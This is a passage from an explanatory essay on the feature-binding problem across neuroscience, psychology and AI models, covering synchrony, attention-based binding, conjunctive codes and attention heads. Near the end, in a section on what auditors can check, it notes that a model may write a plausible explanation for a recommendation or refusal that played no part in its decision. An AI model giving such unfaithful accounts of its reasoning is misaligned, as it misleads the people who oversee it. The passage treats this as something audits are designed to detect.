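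Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse had already come close to testing whether synchrony marks parts of the same region. They recorded from monkeys that viewed a figure made of line segments on a background of other segments. They kept the stimulus inside the receptive fields of two recording sites constant and varied whether those fields fell on the same region. Synchrony was the same in both cases. Shadlen and Movshon praised the design but noted that the correlation peaks were very broad, so they may not have reflected precisely timed spikes.

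Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse (2004), in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex*, then ran a test much like the proposed one. Each monkey fixed its gaze on a small spot connected to one of two curves. It had to mentally trace that curve to a circle at the other end, ignoring the second curve, and then move its eyes to the circle. The researchers compared pairs of V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay on the same curve with pairs whose receptive fields lay on different curves.

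According to Roelfsema's summary, the neurons showed no gamma synchrony during this task. They synchronised loosely, with peaks about 100 ms wide, but the correlation coefficients were only around 0.01. On average, synchrony was similar for neurons responding to the same curve and neurons responding to different curves. One of the three monkeys showed no synchrony at all, although it also had to group the contours to do the task. The researchers could also design displays in which grouping the contours reduced synchrony.

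A correlation of 0.01 between two neurons doesn't by itself rule out a synchrony code, since small correlations can add up across thousands of cells. The similar values for same-curve and different-curve pairs are stronger evidence against one, because adding more cells wouldn't help if their synchrony didn't depend on the grouping. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect of grouping on firing rates. From trial to trial, these rose and fell together most strongly in neurons that responded to the same object, mainly because of fluctuations in attention.

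These recordings came from V1, so synchrony might still bind features in other areas or between areas. Roelfsema doubts this because gamma synchrony disappears over a few millimetres of cortex, but the neurons that represent an animal's head and legs can be centimetres apart in human V1 if the image is large. Between V1 and the next area, V2, spikes synchronise only weakly, and only if the receptive fields overlap. The V2 spikes also lag the V1 spikes by about 3 ms. If each of three further stages added the same delay, the last would lag V1 by 12 ms, roughly half of a 40 Hz cycle, and its neurons would fire during the part of the cycle allotted to a different object.

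Slower rhythms can connect neurons that are farther apart, and some researchers have suggested that alpha oscillations (8 to 12 Hz) bind features instead. Roelfsema points out that some people have no clear alpha rhythm, whereas people with binding problems have severe symptoms that would be hard to miss. Alpha also weakens when a stimulus appears and when people attend to it, which is when they would need to group its features.

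*Population response to contextual influences in the primary visual cortex* provides good evidence that synchrony carries information about contours. The populations of neurons responding to a target and to the elements flanking it synchronised more when the elements lined up with the target than when they were at right angles to it. This synchrony distinguished the two arrangements better than the size of the response did. But lining up is a property of the stimulus, and the result doesn't settle whether the brain uses synchrony to decide which contours belong to one object.

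Synchrony could also be a by-product of grouping. Martin and von der Heydt (2015) propose in *Spike synchrony reveals emergence of proto-objects in visual cortex* that feedback circuits group features into rough objects by strengthening the responses of the neurons involved. Neurons that receive feedback from the same circuit share an input, so they should tend to fire together. On this account, an experimenter can use synchrony to find the circuit even if no other neuron uses the synchrony as a signal.

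### Making synchronous spikes on purpose

Stimulating neurons can settle whether the brain responds differently to synchronous spikes, which recording can't. In *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, Histed and Maunsell (2013) used optogenetics, giving excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of mice a protein that makes them respond to light. They trained the mice to report when light had activated these neurons. Some light pulses lasted a few milliseconds and produced a tight burst of spikes, while others lasted up to 100 ms and spread the spikes out.

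The total amount of light predicted how often the mice detected a pulse. For the same total, they did no better with short pulses or with trains of pulses at various frequencies up to the gamma range. The mice detected small increases in activity, averaging 1.1 spikes per second over 100 ms, or about one additional spike for every nine neurons.

This may seem odd, since a single neuron often needs several inputs close together in time before it fires. Histed and Maunsell's explanation is that neurons in a working brain receive constant background activity, which repeatedly brings them near the point of firing. One more input then slightly raises the probability of a spike whenever it arrives. The total response of a large population therefore depends on the number of inputs rather than their exact timing.

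The result undermines an assumption behind binding by synchrony, that spikes have more effect when they arrive together. The mice only had to detect activity, not work out which features went together, so the experiment didn't test binding directly. A task that required them to pair features might still depend on timing. Roelfsema also acknowledges that activating neurons directly with light differs from activating them with a visual stimulus.

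### Communication through coherence

The neuroscientist Pascal Fries has developed a related hypothesis, communication through coherence, in which rhythm has a somewhat different role. If a group of receiving neurons becomes more and less excitable in a regular cycle, spikes that arrive when the neurons are most excitable have a much larger effect than spikes that arrive at other times. When two groups of neurons send signals to these receivers, the receivers can respond mainly to one group by matching its rhythm.

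In this version, the receivers can read the code without searching for coincidences among thousands of spikes, because their own rhythm determines which input gets through. This version also fits the finding that attention strengthens gamma oscillations. But it still requires rhythms in different areas to stay synchronized, so the weak synchrony and the delays between areas are evidence against it too.

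An experiment by Markus Siegel and colleagues may be the best evidence for separate channels in time. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex while monkeys remembered two items during a delay, then tried to decode each item from the activity at different points in the gamma cycle. Decoding was about 7% better at the best point than at the worst, and the best points for the two items were about 5 ms apart.

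Roelfsema replies that both items could be decoded throughout the cycle, with accuracy always above 90% of its maximum. If each item had its own part of the cycle, its signal should largely disappear during the other's part. A receiving circuit might amplify the small difference, but a decoding analysis can't show that such a circuit exists.

Roelfsema also replies that recent work suggests the signals one area sends to another may themselves produce the shared rhythm, so the rhythm need not be a condition for communication. He adds that the strength of gamma depends heavily on the stimulus. Gratings and red surfaces produce a lot of it and many other stimuli don't, yet he knows of no evidence that people perceive gratings or red surfaces in a special way.

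Von der Malsburg (2018) now argues in *Concerning the Neuronal Code* that the neural code consists of structured fragments of network that form by self-organisation. He is still concerned with relations between cells, and connections were already central to his 1981 theory. Roelfsema instead proposes that the brain marks an object by raising the firing rates of the neurons that represent it.

### Networks with built-in oscillations

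Whether or not brains bind by synchrony, engineers can build networks that do. Some use complex numbers, which have both a length and an angle, called the phase. If the red square has phase α and the blue circle has phase β, the scene becomes

e^(iα)(red + square) + e^(iβ)(blue + circle).

Swapping the colours and subtracting the new sum from the original gives (e^(iα) − e^(iβ))(red − blue), which is zero only if the two phases or the two colours are the same. The sum therefore preserves the pairing, unlike plain addition.

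*Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022) describes a network of this kind. It is an autoencoder, meaning that it is trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The length of each activation represents whether a feature is present, and the phase represents which features belong together. Phase affects the computation because two inputs of equal length reinforce each other if their phases match and cancel out if their phases are opposite. After training on unlabeled images of several objects, the network assigned the objects different phases. The researchers then grouped the phases to recover each object's outline.

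A successor, *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), replaces the phase with a direction in *n*-dimensional space. Reconstruction and object separation both improved as *n* increased, and a network with enough dimensions separated ten objects at once. The method could also separate objects in real photographs if it started from the features of a pretrained vision transformer. It did worse on coloured shapes as the number of possible colours increased.

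These ten objects don't refute Shadlen and Movshon's calculation that a gamma cycle can hold only a few. A space with *n* dimensions has *n* directions at right angles to each other, so it can hold more objects as *n* grows. A spike's time within a cycle has only one dimension, and neurons can't add more.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built networks whose units actually influence each other's rhythm over time. They started from the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators fall into step:

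dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator *i*, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection from oscillator *j*. If two oscillators have the same natural speed and the same connection *J* in both directions, the gap between their phases, Δ, changes at the rate −2J sin Δ. They end up moving together when *J* is positive and half a cycle apart when it is negative. With positive connections within objects and negative ones between them, the oscillators representing a scene would form groups that match its objects.

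The network still needs the right connections, and finding them is the same problem Shadlen and Movshon raised about the brain, that something has to compute the grouping. Miyato and colleagues replaced each phase with a unit vector of several dimensions, which every layer updates repeatedly, and let the network learn the connections in training. In one version, an attention mechanism like a transformer's also adjusts the connections to suit each image.

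The network also has an explicit reader, a readout module that takes weighted sums of the vectors after the updates and measures their lengths. With equal weights of one, the sum of two unit vectors has length 2 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and zero if they are opposite. Rotating the whole pattern doesn't change the length, so it reflects only how the oscillators are aligned with each other. A readout unit that summed only "red" and "square" would be a red-square detector again, which illustrates Shadlen and Movshon's point that a reader of synchrony is hard to distinguish from a cell that detects a combination.

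Miyato and colleagues tested how well the network separates objects in CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated images of textured shapes. They compared the network with models that give each object its own "slot", a separate vector for its features. The scores measure how closely a model's grouping of the pixels in the objects matches the true grouping, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | CLEVRTex | Unfamiliar images | Camouflaged objects |
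|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| ISA-TS, a later slot model | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| Kuramoto network with attention | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

The oscillator network was competitive with slot models but not clearly better. On a second measure, which scores how well the outlines overlap, the Kuramoto network reached 59.7 on the main set and the best slot model reached 68.7. Miyato and colleagues also trained a counterpart without the Kuramoto updates, and its features corresponded less closely to objects, so the oscillations helped. They note that it had been hard to extend earlier synchrony models from artificial images to natural ones. Their results show that synchrony can bind features in a network designed for it, but this was not the main doubt about synchrony in brains.

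### Why transformers have no spike timing

An ordinary transformer has nothing that could synchronise. At each layer and token position, a unit outputs a single number. Like a firing rate, the number is higher when the response is stronger, but it isn't an average over separate spikes whose timing could differ. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) argue similarly in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* that standard units roughly model how intensely a neuron fires, whereas oscillating units model how neurons exchange information through their rhythms.

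A transformer computes in steps, but it doesn't use separate steps for separate objects. Every token position in the prompt goes through the same layers in the same order, whichever colour belongs to the square. The chip may do the calculations for "red" before or after those for "square", but the order doesn't change the result, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model also generates text one token at a time, but these steps correspond to positions in the text rather than to the objects it describes.

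The more general idea of a shared tag could still apply to transformers. Two ordinary numbers can store an angle, just as a complex number does, so a transformer could in principle give "red" and "square" a common tag in their vectors. The failure to find synchrony in monkeys' brains is not evidence against this. Researchers have to look for such a tag in the directions of the vectors, because the model has no firing times to record.

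### How an audit could repeat these mistakes

Suppose an auditor studying how a language model represents who lives where finds that its vectors for "Alice" and "Laos" are more alike when Alice lives in Laos. The similarity may not come from binding, because the words of a bound pair usually also appear in the same clause, and attention heads may mix the vectors of nearby words for other reasons. Concluding that similarity is the model's code for binding would repeat the mistake of the cat experiments, where a long bar differed from two short ones in more than the number of objects.

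A better test separates the pairing from these other differences. In "Alice and Bob live in Laos and Peru respectively", the word "Laos" is closer to "Bob" but belongs with "Alice". If "Laos" still resembles "Alice" more than "Bob", distance can't be the reason. The auditor should also swap the countries, since the model may already associate Alice with Laos. The test needs many names and countries, and the auditor should report every layer and attention head examined, including those without the effect. Otherwise a few striking cases could have too much influence, as the two pairs of recording sites did in the cat study.

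Even a measure that passes this test may be a by-product, as synchrony may be in Martin and von der Heydt's account. Language models can carry information about binding without using it, so the auditor needs to identify which later component uses the similarity and how. The auditor could change how similar the two vectors are while preserving what each represents on its own, much as Histed and Maunsell changed the timing of spikes while keeping the total light constant, and then ask the model where Alice lives. Asking whether the text mentions Laos would be too easy, because the model could answer without the pairing.

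An auditor can also check a proposed code against the model's mistakes, as Shadlen and Movshon suggested doing with monkeys. When the model wrongly answers that Alice lives in Peru, a real code for the pairing should usually link Alice with Peru on that trial. If the measured code still links her with Laos, either the model lost the pairing at a later stage or the auditor has measured something that the answer doesn't depend on.

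## Attending to one object at a time

A system that selects one object at a time needs no timing code to keep features together, but it takes longer because it processes the objects in sequence. Psychologists looked for this delay in visual search, where people try to find a target among distractors.

### The cost of each added item

In *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade had six people look for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts. Every distractor shared either the target's colour or its shape, so only the conjunction of green and T identified the target. In a second condition, the distractors were the same but the target was either a blue letter or an S, so it had a colour or shape that no distractor had. Each card held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, and people pressed one key if they found a target and another if they didn't. The slopes are the extra response time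 for each added letter.

| Target | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (green T) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Single feature (blue letter or S) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

If people check one item every *t* milliseconds and stop when they find the target, they check all *n* items when the target is absent but only (*n* + 1)/2 on average when it is present. The slopes of response time against *n* should then be *t* and *t*/2. The measured ratio was 0.43, close to a half, and Treisman and Gelade estimated that people checked an item about every 60 ms.

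When the card held a single letter, people recognised the conjunction as quickly as the single features, so looking for a conjunction slowed people down only when other items were present. Two people continued practising for 1,664 trials, but their response times still rose linearly with the number of letters, so they had apparently not developed a "green T" detector.

A search can also be slow without proceeding item by item. People sometimes took three seconds to find a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, although size alone identified it. But their response times levelled off as the display grew, while the times for conjunctions rose steadily.

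The gap between the two kinds of search is easy to reproduce. *Scene memory and spatial inhibition in visual search* found slopes of 0 ms for a single feature and 34 ms for a conjunction, and an online experiment in *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* found slopes of 6.5 and 81.9 ms. Researchers disagree about what the slopes mean.

### Serial or parallel?

The Psychonomic Society's *“Popout” and the Airbus A380* explains that a parallel search can also slow down with every added item if the items share a limited resource. Suppose the visual system works on all *n* items at once and completes one every *t* milliseconds on average, with the remaining items taking over the freed capacity. If the target is equally likely to finish at any point in the order, its average position is (*n* + 1)/2. The last item finishes after *nt* milliseconds. A serial search would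 give the same results, so average response times can't distinguish the two kinds of search.

The two-to-one ratio doesn't always appear either. In *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, Pashler (1987) had people search for a green T among 2, 4 or 8 items and found that search time rose with the number of items at nearly the same rate whether or not the target was there. McLeod, Driver and Crisp reported in *Visual search for a conjunction of movement and form is parallel* that some conjunctions don't seem to need a serial search.

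People may also search only part of a display. *How serial is serial processing in vision?* describes a search for a combination of colour and orientation in which response times depended on the ratio of the two distractor types. People seemed to scan only one type, and which one depended on the display. If a green T is hidden among 25 green Xs and 5 brown Ts, for example, it would make sense to check only the Ts.

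Even the way people respond affects the slope. Kristjánsson (2015), in *Reconsidering Visual Search*, asked eight people to find the odd one out in displays such as a white ring among white disks and black rings. Response times on target-present trials rose slightly with the number of items when people pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent", but fell when they pressed a key only if they found a target. The displays were the same in both tasks, so the slope can't be a pure measure of how much attention a search requires. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, agreed that slopes don't sort searches into serial and parallel ones, but thought that researchers could still learn something about the mechanism from slopes if they used them carefully.

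Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, go further and model search without any covert shifts of attention. Their computer models include eye movements, a strategy for the task and the limits of peripheral vision, and they closely fit the response times and errors in a standard set of experiments. A fixation lasts about 250 ms, so a person who takes in five items per fixation spends only 50 ms on each. Researchers had often dismissed eye movements because 250 ms is far longer than the typical search time per item.

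Conjunction search is therefore slower, but the slopes don't establish that people bind features one object at a time. People could be processing small groups of objects together, or skipping many of the distractors. The case for serial binding needs evidence about the brain.

### A patient whose colours drifted

Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman studied R.M., a man who had lost much of his parietal cortex on both sides after two strokes. He had Balint's syndrome, in which people struggle to see more than one object at a time or to say where an object is. When the researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he reported a yellow X. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, he said things such as "the color is floating off to one side".

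*The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem* (Reynolds and Desimone, 1999) reports that R.M. often made such errors even after looking at two letters for up to 10 seconds. A lack of viewing time therefore can't explain them. He did better at tasks that demanded less attention, such as noticing an item that stood out from the rest. The parietal cortex helps to track where things are, and the case is good evidence that binding depends on it. But we can't tell from a single patient with extensive damage whether he had lost the locations themselves or the ability to direct attention to them.

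Recordings from monkeys suggest how attention could help. Neurons in higher visual areas have large receptive fields, which often contain several objects. Reynolds and Desimone found that when two stimuli fall inside a neuron's receptive field, its response is roughly a weighted average of its responses to each alone:

r = w·r_A + (1 − w)·r_B.

A neuron that fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar and 10 times for a horizontal one might fire 25 times when both are in its receptive field. If the monkey attends to the vertical bar, that bar's weight in the average, *w*, moves towards 1 and the rate returns to about 40. If it attends to the horizontal bar, the rate falls to about 10. Attention affects a colour-tuned neuron in the same way, so while attention stays on one bar, both neurons respond as if that bar were alone, and their signals carry information about the same object.

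### How rate enhancement spreads

Roelfsema extends this idea from a single location to a whole object. The clearest example is the curve-tracing task described earlier, where a monkey mentally follows one of two curves to a circle at its far end.

During roughly the first 100 ms, signals sweep forward from lower to higher visual areas. V1 neurons respond to short pieces of contour, and neurons further along respond to more complex shapes and object categories. The two curves evoke similar responses at this stage. Some binding happens here, because a neuron tuned to red vertical lines represents that combination by itself. But the monkey has no neuron reserved for this curve, so its brain still has to group the curve's pieces.

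In the next 100 to 300 ms, signals also travel back from higher to lower areas and sideways within each area. Neurons that respond to the start of the target curve raise their firing rates first. The increase then spreads to neurons that respond to connected or aligned pieces of contour. In other displays, it spreads between neurons that respond to items of the same colour. Eventually the neurons for the whole target curve, including its circle, fire faster than those for the other curve. In recordings, this difference appears almost simultaneously in V1, V4 and the frontal eye fields, which help to plan eye movements. The frontal eye fields can then use the stronger signal to select the correct circle.

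A neuron's firing rate also depends on the stimulus's contrast, so a bright object that the monkey ignores could produce more activity than a faint one it attends to. Roelfsema answers that attention affects some neurons much more than others. The neurons it barely affects indicate the contrast, and comparing them with the strongly affected ones reveals the increase due to attention.

The scheme has a built-in limit. With a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, enhancing the square might turn the sum of features into

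2·red + 2·square + blue + circle + green + triangle.

This identifies the red square but doesn't specify whether the circle is blue or green. A brain could in principle give every object its own level of firing, but Roelfsema finds it hard to see how later areas would pick out, say, the second-highest level. He concludes that the brain enhances one object and then moves on to the next. In support, he cites an experiment in which people tracing several curves grouped only one at a time.

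### Timing the spread

If enhancement has to spread through an object, people should take longer to judge whether two points belong to the same object when the route between them is harder to cross. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, 2016) tested this with pairs of overlapping shapes. People looked at a point on one shape and decided whether a second point was on the same shape.

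Their "growth-cone" model predicts that grouping spreads quickly through wide regions and slowly through narrow ones. For every position inside a shape, they found the largest circle centred there that fitted within the outline, and assumed that the speed was proportional to its radius, *r*. The time to cross a short stretch *ds* is then proportional to *ds*/*r*. Doubling the size of the picture doubles both *ds* and *r*, so the predicted time stays the same. In the brain, neurons with large receptive fields could cover the wide regions in a few steps, while neurons with small receptive fields cover the narrow parts.

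For scrambled cartoons, which people couldn't easily recognise, the model's predictions correlated with response times at r = 0.76, compared with 0.36 for the length of the shortest path inside the shape and 0.29 for the straight-line distance. Each additional growth cone added about 24 ms to the response time.

The model explained 58% of the variance for scrambled cartoons and 41% for recognisable outlines. For detailed cartoons and colour pictures, it did no better than competing models. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that internal lines, colours and textures, which the model left out, also affect the speed. Recognising an animal might also help people connect its head to its legs without tracing the body between them. The response times are good evidence for a gradual process in simple drawings, but they can't show that a rising firing rate carries it out.

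### Switching off the late response

*The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice* (Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the later activity matters by using light to silence V1 in mice at different times after an image appeared. The mice had to detect either a striped pattern on a plain grey background or a figure with a different texture from its surroundings.

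As Roelfsema describes the results, silencing the entire V1 response left the mice struggling with both tasks. When the silencing began just after the first sweep of activity, they could still detect the stripes on grey but could no longer separate the textured figures from the background. The mice lost the ability that Roelfsema attributes to the later stage, so the late silencing evidently did not just blind them.

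But the silencing removed all late activity in V1, including activity unrelated to enhancement. To show that the difference in activity between figure and background does the grouping, an experiment would have to cancel only that difference. Separating a figure from its background is also simpler than matching two colours to two shapes. And mice may be poor models for people. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* found that mice were much worse than primates at using motion to separate a figure from its background, and memorised the textures instead.

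### Teaching a model to point

A vision language model can also take objects one at a time, by writing about them in sequence. The open model Molmo was trained to "point", or write the coordinates of each object before answering. When asked how many people are in a photograph, it lists each person's position and then the total. Its training rewarded only the text, and so did not require its attention heads to attend to one object after another as it writes. In May 2026, Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether they do.

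For each pair of coordinates, they measured where in the image the model's attention was centred. They kept only the image patches that received more than 90% of the highest attention weight and calculated the weighted average position,

x = Σ xⱼAⱼ / Σ Aⱼ,

where *Aⱼ* is the attention to patch *j* and *xⱼ* is its horizontal position. They did the same for the vertical position. The centre of attention was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19, and further away in earlier and later layers.

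A match could arise even if the attention had no influence on the text. The researchers therefore took two objects, A and B, and replaced the attention map the model used when writing A's coordinates with the one it used for B's. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference from A's coordinates to B's. If the model originally favoured A's by 3 points and favoured B's by 2 after the swap, the shift would be 5. The shift peaked sharply in layer 19, where the match was also closest. It came largely from a few attention heads in that layer, which the researchers named "search heads".

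The swaps also showed that the model keeps some record of its progress, as well as attending to the current object. When it received the map of a later object, it pointed to that object and continued from there, skipping those in between. When it received the map of an earlier object, it returned to where it had been instead of starting again from that object.

A second open model, Qwen2.5-VL, also had search heads. Haputhanthri and colleagues stopped the most important ones from attending to the image and tested the model on 100 examples. Blocking even a few lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking random heads or the lowest-scoring ones made little difference. This shows that the model depends on what these heads read from the image. The swaps in Molmo are better evidence that such heads determine which object comes next.

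### What the training improved

The researchers' comparison of immediate answers with pointing, mentioned earlier, used versions of Qwen2.5-VL and covered three tasks.

| Task | Training | Harder test | Immediate answer | Pointing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a coloured letter | 2,000 scenes with 50 objects, at most one a target | Up to 50 targets | Did not generalise | Generalised |
| Count drawn objects | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Fell to 0% on larger counts | Generalised well |
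| Count objects in photographs | 21,699 images with up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Generalised poorly | Better, but still struggled |

Both versions were nearly perfect at finding a single target. Adding targets should have made the search easier, so the immediate-answer model had probably learned some regularity in the training images instead of how to search. Two other models, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed similar trends.

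Besides working serially, the pointing models had the advantage of training examples that contained the colour, shape and position of every object, while the other models saw only the final answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues addressed part of this problem by testing further versions. One described every object but wrote dots in place of the coordinates, and another gave the coordinates after the description. Neither did as well as the version that wrote the coordinates immediately before the description. Choosing a place and then reading off the features there seems to help, which is the order Treisman and Gelade proposed for people.

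Their results show that pointing helps these models handle many objects in unfamiliar displays, but don't quite establish their conclusion that it eliminates binding errors. Counting doesn't require the model to match colours to shapes, and a wrong answer in the search task could come from either missing an object or exchanging features. The scoring of image pairs described earlier would distinguish these two errors.

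### Attention heads and psychological attention

An attention head gives each position *j* a score *sⱼ* for how well it matches what the head is looking for. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the information it reads from each position, *vⱼ*:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),  output = Σ wⱼvⱼ.

The weights add up to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it. This resembles the competition that Reynolds and Desimone found in neurons with two stimuli in their receptive fields. In both cases the output is a weighted average, and selection means moving most of the weight to one item.

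The same arithmetic suggests why conjunctions could be hard for a head. A head that looks for a green T might add 2 to an item's score for each matching feature. The target would then score 4, while a green L or a red T would score 2. Among four such distractors the target receives 65% of the weight, but among 49 it receives only 13%. The rest of the output is a mixture of the distractors' features, so it contains both "green" and "T" even when there is no target. If the distractors were all red, by contrast, any trace of green would reveal the target. A real head may score items differently, but the example shows how adding distractors can cause binding errors without any serial search.

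The two kinds of attention differ in other respects. When a person attends to an object, neurons across much of the cortex respond to it differently, but a head leaves the vectors it reads unchanged and available to every other head. A head also need not pick out one object, and may instead spread its weight over the whole image or attend to a comma. In the cortex, enhancement takes time to spread along a curve, whereas a head weighs all the available positions in a single step.

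Having many heads could let a transformer avoid the one-object limit. Suppose one head selects the red square, another selects the blue circle, and both send their results to the same position. Each color stays paired with its shape if the heads apply different transformations, as in the matrix method described earlier, but the features merge again if both heads apply the same one. Several heads can therefore work like several slots, but only if the model learns to keep their outputs distinct and later layers learn to read them. Different positions can also bind different objects at the same time, which further increases the network's capacity.

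So nothing in the architecture forces a transformer to handle one object at a time. But the immediate-answer models also had many heads and still failed on unfamiliar displays, which shows that parallel heads alone aren't enough. Those models were fairly small and trained on narrow tasks, so their failure doesn't show how many objects a larger model could bind at once. Pointing gives a model a new round of computation for each object, and the written description stays in the text, where the model can consult it without binding those features again.

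### What an auditor can check

When a model reports on one object at a time, an auditor can check each step against the input. If the model points to a letter and calls it a gray F, the auditor can look at that spot in the image. Similarly, an auditor could ask a model to go through a transcript one statement at a time, giving each statement's location before naming the speaker and judging whether the statement is a lie. A wrong pairing would then appear at a particular step instead of being hidden in a single verdict.

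The written steps might still have little effect on the verdict. To test this, the auditor could change one entry, such as the speaker of the only false statement, and let the model continue. If it still names the original speaker as the liar, it is probably drawing on the transcript directly or had already computed the verdict. The auditor can also swap attention maps, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did, to see whether the model's attention controls which statement it describes.

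The close match between Molmo's attention and the coordinates it writes is weak evidence about written reasoning in general. To write correct coordinates, a model has to get the position from the image, so the task almost requires a link between attention and text. But a model explaining why it recommended a drug or refused a request can write a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. Even in the pointing task, attention to the right object doesn't guarantee that the model read its colour correctly.

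The link can also vary between models that write in the same format. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL to point to objects in random order, and it was robust to 600 swaps of attention maps. An auditor who had validated the swapping test on the ordinary pointing model would have to validate it again on this one, even though the two models' written answers look alike.

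## Units that stand for combinations of features

A conjunctive code has a separate unit for every combination of features, so it binds red to square without relying on timing or attention. A compositional code uses the same "red" unit or direction for every red object.

According to *The Importance of Being Relevant* (Jaswal, 2012), the proposal that specialised cells bind features goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to combinations of features. The main objection was that this proposal would require too many cells.

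### How many units would it take?

With four feature dimensions, such as colour, shape, size and texture, and ten values of each, 40 units can represent every feature, but representing every conjunction takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. Shadlen and Movshon put the density of cortex at about 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so 10,000 neurons would easily fit in a brain, filling only a tenth of a cubic millimetre. However, each further dimension multiplies the total by ten, and with twelve dimensions the neurons would fill ten litres, several times the volume of a human brain.

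Shadlen and Movshon see no combinatorial explosion at a single location, where four units can encode whether a contour is horizontal or vertical and red or green. The number of units needed becomes unmanageable for whole objects, because their parts can appear in any arrangement across space.

Dedicated units also make learning harder, and adding neurons would not help. If an animal learns through a red-square unit that red squares contain food, it has learned nothing about red triangles, which activate a different unit.

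### Overlapping combinations

The count of 10,000 assumes one unit for each complete combination. In *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the “Binding Problem”?* (1999), Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio argued that units for partial, overlapping combinations are enough, as did Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell. The four dimensions in the example form six pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 600 units for combinations such as "red and square" or "square and large". Together these units identify any scene of two objects, because they determine which colour goes with which shape, which shape with which size, and so on.

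Units that stand for pairs of features may fail to distinguish two scenes with four objects each. Suppose one scene contains a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle, and another contains the same objects with the sizes swapped. Both scenes contain every pairing of colour with shape, colour with size and shape with size exactly once, so every pair unit responds the same way to both. A single unit for "large red square" would distinguish these two scenes, but other crowded scenes would need other units.

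A unit can also respond to several unrelated combinations, which is called coarse coding. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give an example with three colours, three shapes and one unit for each of the six features. They add a seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Together, the seven units distinguish all 18 possible scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. For instance, a red circle with a green square activates the seventh unit, but a red square with a green circle does not.

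With three objects, one in each colour and each shape, the added unit is no longer enough. All six feature units are active in every such scene, and the six possible pairings produce these responses:

| Shapes of the red, green and blue objects | Seventh unit | Red circle | Red square | Green square or blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, square, triangle | On | On | Off | On |
| Circle, triangle, square | On | On | Off | Off |
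| Square, circle, triangle | On | Off | On | On |
| Square, triangle, circle | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Triangle, square, circle | On | Off | Off | On |
| Triangle, circle, square | Off | Off | Off | Off |

The seventh unit is on for four pairings and off for two. Replacing it with the three units in the last columns gives every pairing its own pattern. These three units also distinguish the 18 two-object scenes. A fully conjunctive code would need nine units.

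In principle, a code can use far fewer units than there are combinations to represent. The 10,000 objects from the earlier example make about 50 million scenes of two different objects, and 26 on/off units have enough patterns to give each scene its own. But if the patterns were assigned arbitrarily, a later neuron could not detect whether a scene contained anything red without a long list of exceptions, and no pattern would help with a scene that was new to the system. The number of units is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, and the harder question is whether a code with few units can still generalise.

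O'Reilly and Busby tested this by training a small network on pairs of objects placed on a 4 × 4 grid. It had to identify the object at a given location, locate a given object, and report how the two objects were arranged. Each object combined two of eight features, giving 28 possible objects, and the researchers left two of these objects out of training. The network had only 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of the inputs, it was roughly 95% correct on familiar objects in new locations. On the two new objects, more training did not bring its error rate below about 15%.

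Many of the hidden units had learned low-order combinations of object, location and relation. Others represented location regardless of the object, or object features regardless of location, so the network used both conjunctive and compositional coding. The test of new objects was fairly easy, since the network had trained on 26 of the 28 combinations. O'Reilly and Busby thought that the cortex also needs selective attention to deal with binding.

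Coarse codes take a lot of experience to form, so Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, assign them only to the back of the cortex. In their account, the hippocampus rapidly stores whole episodes as separate patterns, and the prefrontal cortex holds temporary bindings while a task needs them. Jaswal objects that models of this kind save units only by adding parts to the architecture.

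### Familiar and arbitrary combinations

The brain may not need the same method to bind every combination of features. As Jaswal reports, Rufin VanRullen distinguishes "hardwired" binding of natural or frequently encountered objects from "on-demand" binding of arbitrary combinations. On-demand binding always requires attention, while hardwired binding requires it only when several objects compete, for example inside one neuron's receptive field. This would explain why people can recognise an animal in a photograph while concentrating on something else, yet mix up the colours of letters. They would have developed detectors for animals through years of experience, but not for an arbitrary combination such as a green N in a psychology experiment.

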